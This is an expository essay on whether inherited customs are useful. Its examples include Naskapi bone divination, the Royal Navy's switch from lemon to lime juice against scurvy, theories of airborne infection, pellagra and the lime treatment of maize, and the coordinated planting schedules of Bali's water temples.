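The Naskapi, who hunted caribou in Labrador, heated a caribou's shoulder blade over hot coals and read the cracks and burnt spots as a map of where to hunt. In 1957 Omar Khayyam Moore argued that this helped them. According to Barrett and Doughty's account of his argument in *Magic, Innovation and Decision Making* (1999), the Naskapi used the bone when game was scarce. Hungry hunters would otherwise have kept returning to places where they had done well before, even after the animals had gone, but the cracks sent them elsewhere.

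Henrich uses the same case in *The Secret of Our Success*, and Nautilus' *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* retells his version. In it, caribou learn to avoid places where hunters have killed other caribou, so hunters who return to the site of their last kill do badly, and the bone makes hunters less predictable.

Using a cracked bone to choose where to hunt works better than a fixed habit only if the caribou respond to the hunters. Suppose the caribou are in the eastern valley on 70% of days and in the western valley on 30%, whatever the hunters do. Hunters who always go east find them on 70% of days, while hunters who choose a valley at random find them on only half (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3). But if the caribou avoid whichever valley the hunters favour, hunters with a fixed habit may find them on far fewer than half of days. For the bone to help, it would also have to crack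 unpredictably, and the hunters would have to go where it pointed.

Moore offered no count of successful hunts to support his hypothesis. In 1983 the anthropologists Lothar Vollweiler and Alison Sanchez argued that the hypothesis fails on nearly every point. They found that hunters did not choose at random, that caribou numbers did not rise and fall with human hunting, and that people commonly steered divination towards what they already wanted to do. They also found no other society in which divination made people hunt or farm at random.

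Another difficulty is that people ask oracles about more than hunting. According to The Field Museum's catalogue entry *shoulder blade*, the neighbouring Montagnais also consulted oracles about the weather, illness and personal matters. Being unpredictable may help a hunter surprise a caribou, but it gives no such advantage against a storm.

Hong's reassessment of divination gives another reason for doubt. He argues that people use divination mainly to get accurate information, and notes that they often repeat a reading to make sure of the answer, as Greek and Chinese generals did before battles. Someone who only needed an arbitrary direction could stop after the first reading. Repetition does not necessarily make the choice less random, but it does if people continue until they get an answer they find believable.

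People can test an oracle ingeniously and still keep a useless one. The Azande of central Africa fed poison to a chicken, whose death would mean that, say, a man was guilty of adultery. They then poisoned a second chicken and accepted the first answer only if the second bird met the opposite fate. This guards against poison that is too strong or too weak, but not against chance. If each bird has an even chance of dying, the test will convict the man a quarter of the time, clear him a quarter of the time, and give no valid verdict half the time.

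Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, use a model to show how people can come to overrate methods such as divination. One reason is that they hear more about successes than failures. Suppose a diviner guesses the sex of 100 unborn babies and gets 50 right. If families mention every correct prediction but only a third of the wrong ones, their neighbours will hear of 50 successes and about 17 failures, and will think the diviner is right about three-quarters of the time.

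Hong and Henrich asked 47 Yi adults in south-west China how often divination and magic work. The most common answer was about three-quarters of the time, the average was 64%, and 9% said never. Most people thought these methods were imperfect but still worth using. Relying on them can be dangerous. Local doctors complained that people who tried traditional healing first sometimes reached hospital only after an illness such as appendicitis had become much worse.

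### How practices come to look effective

The anthropologist Manvir Singh offers a general explanation for practices like these in *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*. He argues that people keep and pass on whatever seems to them to meet their goals, a process he calls subjective selection. It closely resembles payoff-biased copying. If two healers have equally useless treatments and one seems more convincing, more people will learn from that healer. The pupils will alter the treatment a little and keep the most convincing changes. After many generations, the treatment may look very effective without curing anyone.

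*Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold* (Singh, 2025) uses this to explain why distant societies have such similar traditions. People everywhere want to heal illness, explain misfortune and calm their babies, so they end up with similar practices that seem to work.

When a way of calming a baby seems to work, it usually does, because parents find out within minutes whether a song has stopped the crying and can try another the next day. People can also judge medical treatments this way when the difference in how well they work is large enough. Many of the villagers Hong and Henrich met clearly preferred modern treatment because they had seen it work.

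A tradition's apparent effect can differ from its real effect when a harm is slow, as with kuru, or when most people would have recovered anyway, as with many of the illnesses that doctors treated by bleeding. The same can happen when the danger is rare. If one voyage in 200 ends in shipwreck, a worthless charm will seem to work 199 times out of 200, and a real precaution that halves the danger will seem to work 399 times out of 400. A sailor who made 100 voyages could not tell which one worked, so subjective selection might keep the charm and discard the precaution.

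Singh's account implies that traditions should work better when people can more easily judge the results, not that most traditions are useless. If he is right, tools should generally work better than remedies, and remedies for thirst or a dislocated shoulder should work better than remedies for infertility.

### What defenders can answer

Supporters of the selection account reply that they never claimed every tradition is wise, and Boyd and colleagues expect people to copy some harmful customs. Henrich also supervised *The Evolution of Ineffective Technologies in Human Societies* (Hong, 2022), a doctoral thesis on why people keep methods that do not work. So bloodletting and kuru do not refute the theory. But a theory that allows for both good and bad customs gives no reason to presume that a particular custom is good, unless it also predicts when each kind is likely.

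Harpine (1993), in *The Appeal to Tradition*, defends arguments from tradition but thinks they are more reliable when the environment is stable and there has been a wide range of variations to select from. The Fore's funerals fail the first condition, because the arrival of a new infection changed their environment. The second condition is hard to check, because people who have followed one recipe for as long as anyone remembers may not know what alternatives their ancestors tried.

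Another reply is that a custom may have a function that outsiders miss. Anthropologists have suggested that divination calms people, settles disputes or helps rulers to justify their power. For example, when someone moves away from his relatives to build a house, they have less reason to take offence if a diviner chose the site. Hong accepts that divination can have such effects, but points out that most of them depend on people believing its answers. The relatives are unlikely to be satisfied if they think the diviner is guessing.

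This reply is reasonable, but it is too easy to make after the fact. Defenders should name the function before they look at the evidence, and say what they would expect to find if they were wrong. If divination prevents quarrels over house sites, people should use it most when a move is likely to cause offence, and families who use it should quarrel less afterwards than similar families who don't. If reading cracks in bones improved the Naskapi's hunting, hunters who followed the cracks should have killed more caribou than hunters who followed their own judgement. Hunters who threw dice should have done as well as those who used bones, since on Moore's account the benefit came from randomness.

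A custom can serve a real function and still not be adaptive, because it may do more harm than good. Eating the dead gave Fore women meat, which they seldom got otherwise, and probably comforted them, but it also killed them in large numbers. Among the Shona of Zimbabwe, a diviner could settle who had caused a death by witchcraft, and a woman he found guilty could lose her marriage and her home. Any benefit divination had in keeping the peace has to be weighed against that harm.

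### What a fair count would require

To estimate how many traditions are useful, researchers would first have to decide what counts as one tradition. The Tukanoans' cassava recipe could be one useful tradition or five, depending on whether each step counts separately. Researchers would then need a list to sample from. Ethnographers are more likely to write down a strange ritual than an ordinary way of storing grain, so a sample from an ethnographic database would probably contain too many rituals. A better list would come from recording everything that people in randomly chosen villages do over a year.

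Scoring the customs would be harder, because researchers would have to decide in advance which outcomes to measure and what to compare each custom with. A remedy might be better than bloodletting but worse than rest. They would also have to score customs as they work now, since a diet that was safe with hand-pounded rice may not be safe with polished rice. And they would have to include customs that people had recently dropped, or the sample would again contain only customs that had survived.

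Researchers probably couldn't classify many customs. Suppose they sample 100 and find 20 useful, 20 useless and 10 harmful, but can't decide about the other 50. The share of useful customs in the sample could then be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Narrowing that range would require better evidence about the undecided customs, rather than a larger sample studied in the same way. The Fijian study shows how much work it takes to get even moderately good evidence about one set of taboos.

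A single figure for all traditions would not be very useful. If 90% of a people's tools work well and 20% of their remedies do, the overall figure depends mainly on how many of each are on the list. A mother deciding whether to give her child a traditional medicine needs to know how often such medicines work, and she can learn almost nothing about that from the quality of the local bows.

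## Correct practices supported by false theories

A remedy can work even if everyone who uses it is wrong about why. A false theory may even help by persuading people to keep up a practice. Fear of giving a baby smelly joints, for example, may help keep Fijian women from eating moray eel. But people also rely on their theories to judge which changes to a practice are safe. The imaginary apprentice who thought the sinew did nothing but hold the arrowhead on saw no harm in replacing it with a copper ring. People may also give up a practice when they discover that the theory behind it is false. Both have happened in medicine, where doctors wrote down their theories and some of their results.

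### Lemon juice and scurvy

People get scurvy when they eat too little vitamin C, which the human body can't make. Their gums swell, their teeth loosen, and without fresh food they eventually die. *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* (Hemilä, 2022) cites an estimate that scurvy killed over two million sailors in the age of sail. Sailors had long known that citrus fruit helped. Vasco da Gama's crew fell ill off East Africa on the voyage to India that began in 1497, and they recovered within six days of eating oranges, though da Gama credited the good air.

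In May 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, chose 12 men with scurvy whose cases were as similar as possible. He kept them in the same place on the same basic diet and gave each pair a different daily treatment:

- a quart of cider
- drops of elixir of vitriol, which is dilute sulphuric acid
- vinegar
- half a pint of seawater
- two oranges and a lemon
- a paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients, with barley water soured with tamarind

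The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the men eating it was fit for duty, and the other soon recovered enough to nurse the rest.

In *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (1953), the biochemist Harriette Chick, who also ran experiments on scurvy, credits Lind with recognising that a poor diet causes the disease and treats his trial as decisive. But Hemilä points out that Lind gave the trial only three pages in a book of about 350. Elsewhere in the book, Lind argued at length that a lack of fruit and vegetables was not the main cause of scurvy, which he wrongly blamed on damp air. He still recommended greens, which do cure it.

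The Navy took more than forty years to adopt the cure. Its medical board rejected a proposal to supply fruit juice the year after Lind's book came out, according to the James Lind Library. Fresh juice was hard to store on a long cruise, so Lind proposed a condensed juice called "rob", but heating it destroyed much of the vitamin C. Captain James Cook lost nobody to scurvy on a three-year voyage in the 1770s, but he had used fresh greens, sauerkraut, malt and citrus rob together, so nobody could tell which mattered. Sir John Pringle, the president of the Royal Society, favoured malt.

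In 1794 HMS *Suffolk* sailed to Madras with a daily ration of lemon juice for every man, and after 23 weeks at sea nobody had scurvy. The next year the physician Sir Gilbert Blane persuaded the Admiralty to issue lemon juice throughout the Navy, at an ounce a day for each sailor after the first two weeks at sea. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 men with scurvy in 1780, but only two from 1806 to 1810.

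### From lemons to limes

The Navy now knew that lemon juice worked against scurvy, but not which ingredient was responsible. Many people thought it was the acid. As Kodicek (1969) explains, this idea went back to the seventeenth century and led people to use vinegar or sulphuric acid instead of fruit. Lind's trial was some evidence against it, because the men who took vinegar or sulphuric acid did not recover as the men who ate fruit did. But he had tested each treatment on only two men.

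The naval physician Thomas Trotter announced in an 1800 letter, *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid*, that he had cured scurvy with crystals of citric acid, which were cheaper than juice and would keep in any climate. He said they worked as well as fresh fruit. Pure citric acid contains no vitamin C, so his patients must have recovered for another reason, perhaps because they were also getting fresh food.

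Around 1860 the Admiralty stopped buying Mediterranean lemons and switched to West Indian limes. According to an essay on the website Idle Words (2010), the main motive was to buy from British plantations. The change also looked safe, because people called the juice of either fruit "lime juice" and limes were more acidic. Anyone who thought the acid made the juice work would have expected limes to work better.

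Nobody could measure the difference between lemon and lime juice until the First World War, when British troops in the Middle East developed scurvy despite drinking lime juice. In *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), Chick and her colleagues compared the juices by feeding them to animals, since chemists had not yet isolated the vitamin. Fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice. One monkey developed severe scurvy on 5 millilitres of lime juice a day and recovered on the same amount of lemon juice. A guinea pig needed about 1.5 to 2.5 grams of lemon juice a day to stay free of scurvy, so it would need about 6 to 10 grams of lime juice.

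The juice that sailors drank was worse than this. It had stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes, and both air and copper help to destroy vitamin C. When the researchers tested preserved lime juice from army and navy stores, they found no measurable protection.

The acid theory had some basis. In 1907 the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich found that fruit juices keep their ability to prevent scurvy better than most vegetables do, and correctly attributed this to the juices' acidity. Acid helps preserve vitamin C, but acid without the vitamin does not prevent scurvy.

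### Why nobody noticed

Steamships had made most voyages much shorter by 1860, and few sailors other than whalers spent months without fresh food. Chick and her colleagues note that scurvy may take four to eight months to appear on a bad diet. A navy whose well-fed sailors never spend more than three months at sea can therefore make a thousand voyages without a case even if its juice is useless, so this record is not evidence that the juice works, even though it looks like it. In 1867, when the juice was already close to useless, British law required every ship to carry it.

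The failure came to light on Sir George Nares's expedition, which took the *Alert* and the *Discovery* to the Arctic in 1875 to try to reach the North Pole. After the first winter, a party set out over the ice with sledges, and within five weeks half the men had scurvy. Some who had stayed on board and taken their juice every day fell ill too. This was baffling, because the crew of the *Investigator* had spent two hard years in the Arctic from 1850 with hardly any scurvy. An Admiralty inquiry did not find the cause.

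According to the Admiralty's own records, the *Investigator* had carried lemon juice and Nares had carried lime juice, which explains the different results. The historian Alice Henderson Smith worked this out about forty years later. In 1875, people thought that the same remedy had worked on one expedition and failed on another, and some began to suspect that it had never worked.

### The theory of tainted meat

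In the 1890s, members of the Jackson-Harmsworth expedition to Franz Josef Land ate fresh polar bear every day and stayed healthy without lime juice. The men on their ship preferred salted and tinned meat. They took lime juice under the supervision of the doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, but they got scurvy and two of them died. Koettlitz concluded that scurvy was a slow poisoning by ptomaines, substances that bacteria supposedly produced in badly preserved meat. He called the benefit of the traditional remedies "a delusion".

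The theory that tainted meat caused scurvy was reasonable at the time. Researchers had recently found that bacteria cause several major diseases, and fresh meat did prevent scurvy. But fresh meat is both less likely to be tainted than tinned meat and higher in vitamin C, and the expedition could not show which difference mattered.

Frederick Jackson, the expedition's leader, and the physician Vaughan Harley tried to find out by experimenting on monkeys. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), a medical article, describes their results. Monkeys that ate meat from freshly opened tins stayed well, while those that ate meat from tins left open for days developed what looked like scurvy. A third group ate the stale meat with an apple or a banana every day and got a milder form of the disease. The article raises the possibility that lime juice was "a mere fetich" and suggests that shorter voyages and better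 sanitation had helped end scurvy.

Shorter voyages helped keep scurvy away after 1860, but they can't explain why it vanished from Haslar half a century earlier, when British warships under sail blockaded French ports for up to two years at a time. The best evidence against the ptomaine theory was that citrus fruit worked against scurvy. The theory's supporters explained this away by repeating the old mistake of crediting the fruit's acid, which they supposed destroyed the ptomaines or the bacteria that made them.

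Robert Falcon Scott took Koettlitz as his chief doctor when he sailed for the Antarctic in 1901. The medical staff inspected every tin of food as it was opened and threw out any they doubted, but men still got scurvy. This was close to a fair test of the theory that tainted meat caused the disease, since the meat was preserved but apparently untainted. Scott kept the theory and decided that the amount of poison must have been too small to see or smell.

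He then switched his crew to fresh seal meat, which cured them. Fresh meat was too heavy for the long sledge journey south, so Scott had seal meat boiled repeatedly to dry it out. The tainted-meat theory made this seem as good as fresh meat, just as a false theory had made limes seem an adequate substitute. But the boiling destroyed the vitamin C, and all three men on the journey developed scurvy.

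By Scott's second expedition, in 1910, acid, once considered the cure for scurvy, was a suspected cause. Guly (2011), in *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration*, lists the theories of the time, including Almroth Wright's view that too much acid in the blood caused scurvy. Scott's party therefore brought a sodium salt to make the blood more alkaline. The rations for the journey to the South Pole contained no vitamin C. Edward Evans, who led the last group to turn back, nearly died of scurvy. Chick thought there was "little doubt" that Scott and his companions also had it when they died.

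### Guinea pigs and vitamin C

The Norwegian government had asked for research on a disease that kept breaking out on its ships, and in 1907 Holst and Frølich reported that guinea pigs fed only on grain developed something very like scurvy. Fresh cabbage, carrots or fruit juice prevented and cured it, while dried vegetables did little. Guinea pigs were a fortunate choice because they cannot make their own vitamin C. Nearly all other mammals can, except primates and fruit-eating bats, so rats would not have developed scurvy on the same diet.

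Researchers could now test a food without waiting for scurvy to break out on a long voyage. They could also vary one thing at a time, such as how long they cooked cabbage. In 1912 the biochemist Casimir Funk attributed scurvy and other diseases to a lack of nutrients he named "vitamines". In 1928 Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated a substance from citrus fruit and adrenal glands, and in 1932 he showed that it cured scurvy in guinea pigs. According to Guly, most doctors had accepted the vitamin explanation by about 1920, but some resisted it until then.

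The new theory succeeded partly because it explained what had puzzled people before. Fresh bear meat and lemon juice both contain vitamin C, but tinned meat and old lime juice do not. Anyone who understood this could also judge whether an untried substitute would work.

### Fresh air and infection

Doctors also had a false theory about fresh air, but in this case the practice lost its support when they abandoned the theory. For most of history, Europeans blamed many diseases on miasma, or bad air. Florence Nightingale, who reformed British nursing in the nineteenth century, wrote that "infection acts through the air" and denied that people caught diseases by contact. She was wrong about contact, but she made hospitals cleaner, ventilated them well, moved beds farther apart and isolated patients with tuberculosis, and infections fell.

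By 1900 researchers had shown that people catch cholera mainly from water and malaria from mosquitoes. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces this resistance back to Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island. In an influential 1910 book, Chapin argued that most common infections spread by contact or by large droplets that travel only a short way. He thought it would be "a great relief to most persons" to stop fearing infected air.

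One reason Chapin wanted to be rid of the old belief was that he had found that people who thought germs filled the air of a sickroom saw little point in washing their hands or avoiding contact. *How did we get here*, another history of the subject, also describes his worry that the idea would distract people from better precautions. He was right that contact matters, but he took the lack of good evidence for airborne infection to mean that it hardly ever happened.

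His main argument was that people usually catch diseases from someone close by. Jimenez and colleagues point out that inhaling tiny particles would produce the same pattern, because an infected person's breath is most concentrated near the face and thins out as it mixes with the air in the room. Researchers missed this for decades. In one study, the US military made its barracks less crowded, and illness fell. The researchers took this as proof that droplets were responsible, although spreading the men out would also have reduced how much of one another's air they breathed.

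In the 1930s the engineer William Wells and the physician Mildred Wells set out to test whether infections spread through the air, and critics accused them of reviving miasma theory. They put ultraviolet lamps high up in school classrooms, so that the light could kill germs only in the air, and far fewer children caught measles. Later trials had mixed results, probably because the children in them also shared the air on school buses.

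In 1962, William Wells and his colleagues showed that tuberculosis spreads through the air. For two years they piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs, and about three animals a month became infected. A control group breathed air from the same ward after ultraviolet light had killed the bacteria, and none became infected. But most specialists treated tuberculosis as an exception, and did not widely accept until the 1980s that measles and chickenpox also spread through the air.

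On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that COVID-19 was not airborne except during certain medical procedures, and called claims to the contrary misinformation. It began to promote ventilation that November, but it was December 2021 before its website stated plainly that airborne transmission was important. Jimenez and colleagues, who are on one side of this dispute, argue that because of the delay, people paid too little attention to ventilation and good masks and spent too much money on disinfecting surfaces and putting up plastic screens. They acknowledge that the cost of masks and ventilation may also have made officials reluctant. Their account of Chapin's mistake does not depend on how much the mistake contributed to the delay.

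WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024) largely abandons the division that Chapin's followers relied on. It replaces "droplets" and "aerosols" with "infectious respiratory particles", which vary in size with no cut-off between small and large. These particles can spread disease "through the air" in two ways. People may inhale them at any distance, which WHO calls airborne transmission, or the particles may land directly on someone's eyes, nose or mouth at short range. CIDRAP's *Global health groups propose new terminology for pathogens* notes that WHO had earlier been reluctant to use the word "airborne". The experts still disagreed about some of the science, and WHO said more research was needed before it changed its guidance on preventing infection.

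### Sewers and the Thames

Miasma theory led people to clean up filth, and the practice outlived the theory. In the nineteenth century, Edwin Chadwick and other British reformers noticed that disease was common in poor districts with bad drains and foul smells. They blamed the smells and campaigned to remove the waste. The Romans had drained swamps for a similar reason, and unknowingly reduced malaria by destroying mosquito breeding grounds.

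But because the reformers believed that foul air caused disease, they had no reason to worry about where the waste went once people could no longer smell it at home. They built sewers that emptied into the Thames, which supplied much of London's drinking water, and this helped spread cholera. A reformer who judged the sewers by the air in the streets would have thought them a complete success.

In 1854 the doctor John Snow traced an outbreak of cholera to a water pump in Broad Street and persuaded the local council to remove its handle. The outbreak was already fading, so the removal proved little by itself, and the Board of Health rejected his explanation. Jimenez and colleagues think the reformers were also protecting their reputations, since accepting Snow's explanation would have meant admitting that their sewers had done harm. The authorities accepted his view in 1866, after his death.

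Germ theory then gave a better reason to remove sewage, because human waste can carry the microbes that cause cholera. It also showed what the reformers had got wrong, since waste had to be kept out of drinking water even if it barely smelled. Nightingale also adopted germ theory in her work, and by 1882 she was telling nurses to wash their hands in a chlorine solution because it might destroy germs.

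### When a practice outlives its theory

People kept practising sanitation because germ theory explained why it had worked. Chapin's theory didn't explain how ventilation could have worked, and it didn't seem to need to, because Nightingale had changed cleaning, bed spacing and ventilation together. A follower of Chapin could credit the first two with all the improvement. The same problem had arisen with Cook's sailors. When people adopt several measures at once and never test them separately, they can easily keep the wrong ones after their theory changes.

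How quickly failure shows also matters, but only if people can tell what failed. Scurvy took months to appear, so short voyages ended before it could. Measles appears much sooner, but a patient can't tell whether she caught it from a droplet, a handshake or the air. In both cases people had plenty of experience but learned little from it until someone arranged a comparison that separated the possible causes.

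Experts may reject a practice that works if it conflicts with what they believe. In Vienna in 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis showed that far fewer women died of childbed fever if doctors washed their hands. His colleagues, who blamed miasma and an imbalance of bodily fluids, saw no reason washing should help. They also resented the suggestion that they were killing their patients. The profession did not accept his findings until more than twenty years after his death.

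A correct theory is not always enough to protect people either. In the late nineteenth century, parents and dairies began to heat cow's milk because heat kills germs. But heating also destroyed the little vitamin C that milk contains, and scurvy became common among bottle-fed babies in prosperous homes. Chick reports that scurvy increased as sterilisation became more efficient. Doctors could solve this problem and keep the milk clean by adding orange juice to the babies' diet.

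The safest way to judge a substitute is to test it for the result people want, not for the property they think produces it. The Navy knew that limes were acidic but had not checked whether they prevented scurvy. In 1860 it had no guinea pigs to test them on, and most of its voyages were too short to show whether they worked. It could still have given lemon juice to half the men on a long Arctic voyage and lime juice to the rest, much as Lind had compared six remedies more than a century earlier.

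## What happened when unexplained practices were dropped or left behind

The Royal Navy lost its protection against scurvy by changing one ingredient. Other groups have gone without a whole practice, because they adopted a crop but not the traditional way of preparing it, or because a government told them to abandon the practice. People often cite an example of each, maize in Europe and rice in Bali, as warnings against dropping customs that nobody can explain.

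### What lime does to maize

Cooks in Mexico and Central America boil and steep dried maize in water mixed with wood ash or mineral lime, a process called nixtamalization. According to FAO's *Chemical changes*, the alkali makes the starch swell and weakens the cell walls, so the hull washes off easily. The softened grain can then be ground into a dough that holds together as a tortilla. Cooks therefore have a good reason to use lime apart from any effect on their health.

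Lime, an alkali, also frees the niacin (vitamin B3) in maize, most of which is otherwise bound to larger molecules and passes through the gut unused. CGIAR's *Nixtamalization* adds that the treatment makes more of the iron usable and reduces mould toxins.

Half a kilogram of maize contains about 10 milligrams of niacin, nearly all of it bound, and about 300 milligrams of tryptophan. The body can turn tryptophan into niacin at a rate of about 60 to 1, which gives about 5 more milligrams. An adult needs about 15 milligrams a day, so someone who eats little except untreated maize gets about a third of what she needs. Treating the maize with lime could bring her close to the full amount, minus whatever niacin washes away, and so could eating a piece of meat every day.

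People who go without niacin for months develop pellagra. Their skin becomes rough and inflamed, they have diarrhoea and become confused, and some die.

### Maize without lime

Spanish ships brought maize to Europe in the 1490s, but Europeans did not adopt the practice of treating it with lime. Southern Foodways Alliance's *Malnourished* attributes this to ignorance. Yet Europeans ground maize in mills and ate it as porridge or bread, so they did not need a dough that would hold together. A visitor who followed Chesterton's rule and asked a Mexican cook why she used lime would probably have heard that it loosened the hulls and helped make tortillas, and could reasonably have decided that he did not need it at home.

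In 1735 the physician Gaspar Casal described pellagra among poor peasants in northern Spain. The disease later became common in northern Italy, where many peasants lived on polenta. An official count in 1881 found about 100,000 cases there. Many Italian doctors blamed mouldy maize. Cases fell in the early twentieth century as peasants began to eat a more varied diet, although nobody yet knew about niacin.

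American doctors took little notice of pellagra until 1902. American Heritage's *Forgotten Plague* describes a Georgia farmer who had fallen ill every spring for 15 years. His doctor recognised the disease and told him to avoid rotten corn and move somewhere cooler.

Early counts of pellagra cases in the American South are unreliable. Hektoen International (2018) gives nearly 16,000 cases in eight states by 1912, with up to 40% of patients dying, while Discover gives 30,000 in South Carolina alone. *The Rise and Fall of Pellagra in the American South*, by Clay, Schmick and Troesken, provides the best estimate for the peak. Official statistics recorded 6,824 deaths in 1928, which implies about 230,000 cases if 3% of patients died, but only about 17,000 if 40% did. The 3% figure is more believable because it comes from researchers who went house to house looking for mild cases.

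### Goldberger's experiments

In 1914 the US Public Health Service put Joseph Goldberger in charge of its pellagra research. Many doctors thought the disease was an infection, but Goldberger noticed that inmates of asylums and orphanages got it while the staff did not. He added milk, eggs, meat and beans to the diet at two Mississippi orphanages, and pellagra almost disappeared.

The next year he tried the reverse at a Mississippi prison farm. Eleven healthy men, whom the governor had promised to pardon, ate mostly maize, white flour, rice and syrup. Within about six months, six of them had the rash. To test whether pellagra was infectious, Goldberger, his wife and several colleagues then injected themselves with blood from patients or swallowed the patients' skin scales and excrement. None of them got pellagra.

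Many officials still did not believe him. James Hayne, a South Carolina doctor who headed a national commission on pellagra, said people were eating the same kind of food as 25 years earlier and asked why they should have "suddenly determined to kill themselves".

Southerners were already cooking most of their maize without lime when the meal itself began to contain less niacin, though it looked the same. In 1900 and 1901 an inventor patented a machine that removed the germ from maize, which made the meal finer and slower to spoil but took out much of the niacin. Railways carried this meal from the Midwest to the South. In a survey of six South Carolina mill towns, almost 60% of residents ate shipped cornmeal every day, and only 12% ate local meal every day.

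### The missing step and the rest of the diet

Poor Southerners ate mainly cornmeal, salt pork and molasses, so pellagra might have been a disease of poverty, regardless of how they prepared their maize. Clay and colleagues separated the effects of diet and income by studying the boll weevil, a beetle that eats cotton and spread through the Carolinas between 1917 and 1922. The weevil made farmers poorer, but it also led them to plant more food. In the counties that had grown the most cotton, the area of maize per person rose by 7.5% relative to other infested counties.

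Pellagra deaths fell about 21% more in these counties than in the others, partly because people moved away. After adjusting for malaria and town living, deaths per head fell about 15% more, but without those adjustments the difference could have been chance. This is moderately good evidence that diet mattered apart from income. Pellagra also fell in the early 1930s, when farmers planted less cotton, even though the Depression had made most people poorer.

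It took both the missing lime and a poor diet to cause an epidemic. Many poor people in Mexico lived largely on lime-treated maize and seldom got pellagra, while better-fed Southerners ate untreated cornbread all their lives without harm. Since either lime or a better diet would have prevented most cases, nobody can divide the deaths between the two causes. As with konzo, skipping a processing step was most dangerous for people who had little else to eat.

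### How Bali's water temples worked

For about a thousand years, Balinese rice farmers have belonged to subaks, associations that share a source of irrigation water. They build a shrine or temple wherever a canal leaves a river, and give thanks there to the goddess of the lake in the island's main volcano. At larger temples, representatives of several subaks agree on when each will flood its fields, plant, and leave the land fallow.

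Their schedule has to deal with both pests and water. If neighbouring fields lie fallow together, insects and rats run out of food and most of them die. Lansing and Miller (2004), in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback*, report that pests destroy about 1% of the crop when farmers harvest together, and sometimes more than 50% when they plant continually. But rice needs the most water at the start of the season, so there is not enough for everyone to plant at once.

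Lansing and Miller explain why upstream farmers, who could take all the water they want, agree to a shared planting schedule. Their model has one upstream farmer and one downstream farmer, and a full harvest is worth 1 to each. If they plant at the same time, the downstream farmer loses δ to water shortage. If they plant at different times, each loses ρ to pests. Their combined harvest is therefore 2 − δ if they plant together and 2 − 2ρ if they don't.

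The upstream farmer always prefers to plant together, but the downstream farmer prefers it only if ρ is greater than δ. If δ is 0.4 and ρ is 0.3, the downstream farmer gets 0.6 by planting together and 0.7 by planting separately. The upstream farmer can persuade the downstream farmer to plant together by giving up some water. If this reduces the upstream farmer's payoff by 0.15 and cuts the downstream farmer's loss to 0.25, they get 0.85 and 0.75, which is more than either would get by planting separately.

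Researchers asked 150 farmers whether pests or water shortages were worse. Nearly all the downstream farmers said water shortages, while the upstream farmers were about evenly divided, roughly as the model predicts.

Lansing, Thurner and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali’s ancient rice terraces*, extended the idea to a grid of 10,000 simulated farms with four possible schedules. In one version, each farm's harvest was:

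*H* = 5 − 0.5/(0.1 + *f*) − 9.6*w*

Here *f* is the share of nearby farms on the same schedule, and *w* is the share of all farms on it. A higher *f* reduces pests, while a higher *w* uses up more water. If farms choose among the four schedules at random, *f* and *w* are both about 0.25 and the harvest is about 1.2. If every farm uses the same schedule, the water shortage destroys the whole crop. If neighbours plant together but the four schedules are evenly spread across the region, the harvest is about 2.1.

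The simulated farmers copied whichever of their four nearest neighbours had the best harvest. Within ten cropping cycles, or about five years, they had formed blocks that planted together, and harvests were close to their maximum. Payoff-biased copying could therefore have produced a good schedule for a whole region without anyone planning it.

Satellite images of six regions of Bali showed blocks similar in size to those in the model. This is limited support for the model, because the match was close only for a particular balance of pests and water, and other processes can produce similar patterns.

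### What continuous cropping did

In the 1970s the Indonesian government tried to increase rice production by requiring Balinese farmers to plant new fast-growing varieties as often as they could, with fertiliser and pesticides. The temples lost control of the planting schedule. By 1977 the new rice covered 70% of the terraces in southern Bali.

Harvests rose at first, but within two years local officials reported "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations", according to Lansing and colleagues. Plant breeders supplied rice that resisted the brown planthopper, but a virus attacked it. The next variety resisted the virus but caught a fungal disease. Harvests fell sharply between 1982 and 1985, and some areas lost nearly everything. In 1985 the public works department of Tabanan, Bali's largest rice-growing district, blamed the pests on farmers abandoning their old coordinated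 schedules. Farmers went back to planting together, and harvests began to recover.

Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer built a simulation of 172 real subaks on two rivers to test whether the temples' schedule had mattered. It included rainfall, river flow, rice growth and pests, and its predicted yields for two harvests in 1989 correlated with the actual yields at about 0.90. They then used it to compare seven ways of organising the planting, from one schedule for everyone to a separate one for each subak. IWMI's *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a reprinted newspaper article from 1994, reports that the temples' system gave the highest yields with either the old rice or the new. According to Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo in *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution*, the model predicted only 4.9 tonnes per hectare with no coordination.

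The size of the loss is less certain than the simulation might suggest. *Balinese rice production*, by Schill, Ran and Ospina, describes a couple of decades of rising production before the problems, not two years. Pesticides also killed insects that eat the pests, so spraying may have caused some of the outbreaks. Lansing accepts this, but says his surveys in the 1990s found far fewer pests where subaks left their fields fallow together.

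The Balinese evidence counts against continuous, uncoordinated planting, but not against the rest of the reform, including the new seeds and fertiliser. On neighbouring Java, the same programme roughly doubled rice production, according to Rice Today's *Prosperity, pollution, and the Green Revolution*.

### Who understood the schedule

Balinese farmers give a religious reason for the temples. *Bali's water temple priests guide a sustainable rice production system*, published by Eco-Business, reports a belief that if people neglect the lake and rice goddesses, the water will stop and the rice will fail. But farmers and priests also told officials that the temple schedule shared out water and controlled pests. Planners dismissed this as religious conservatism, and some official reports called the system a "rice cult".

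Farmers therefore knew that the practice worked, which parts mattered, and much of what would happen if they stopped. They probably did not know how hundreds of local agreements combined to produce good harvests across a river system, which researchers needed a computer to work out. But the planners could have learned about the pests without knowing this, by asking the farmers and taking their answer seriously.

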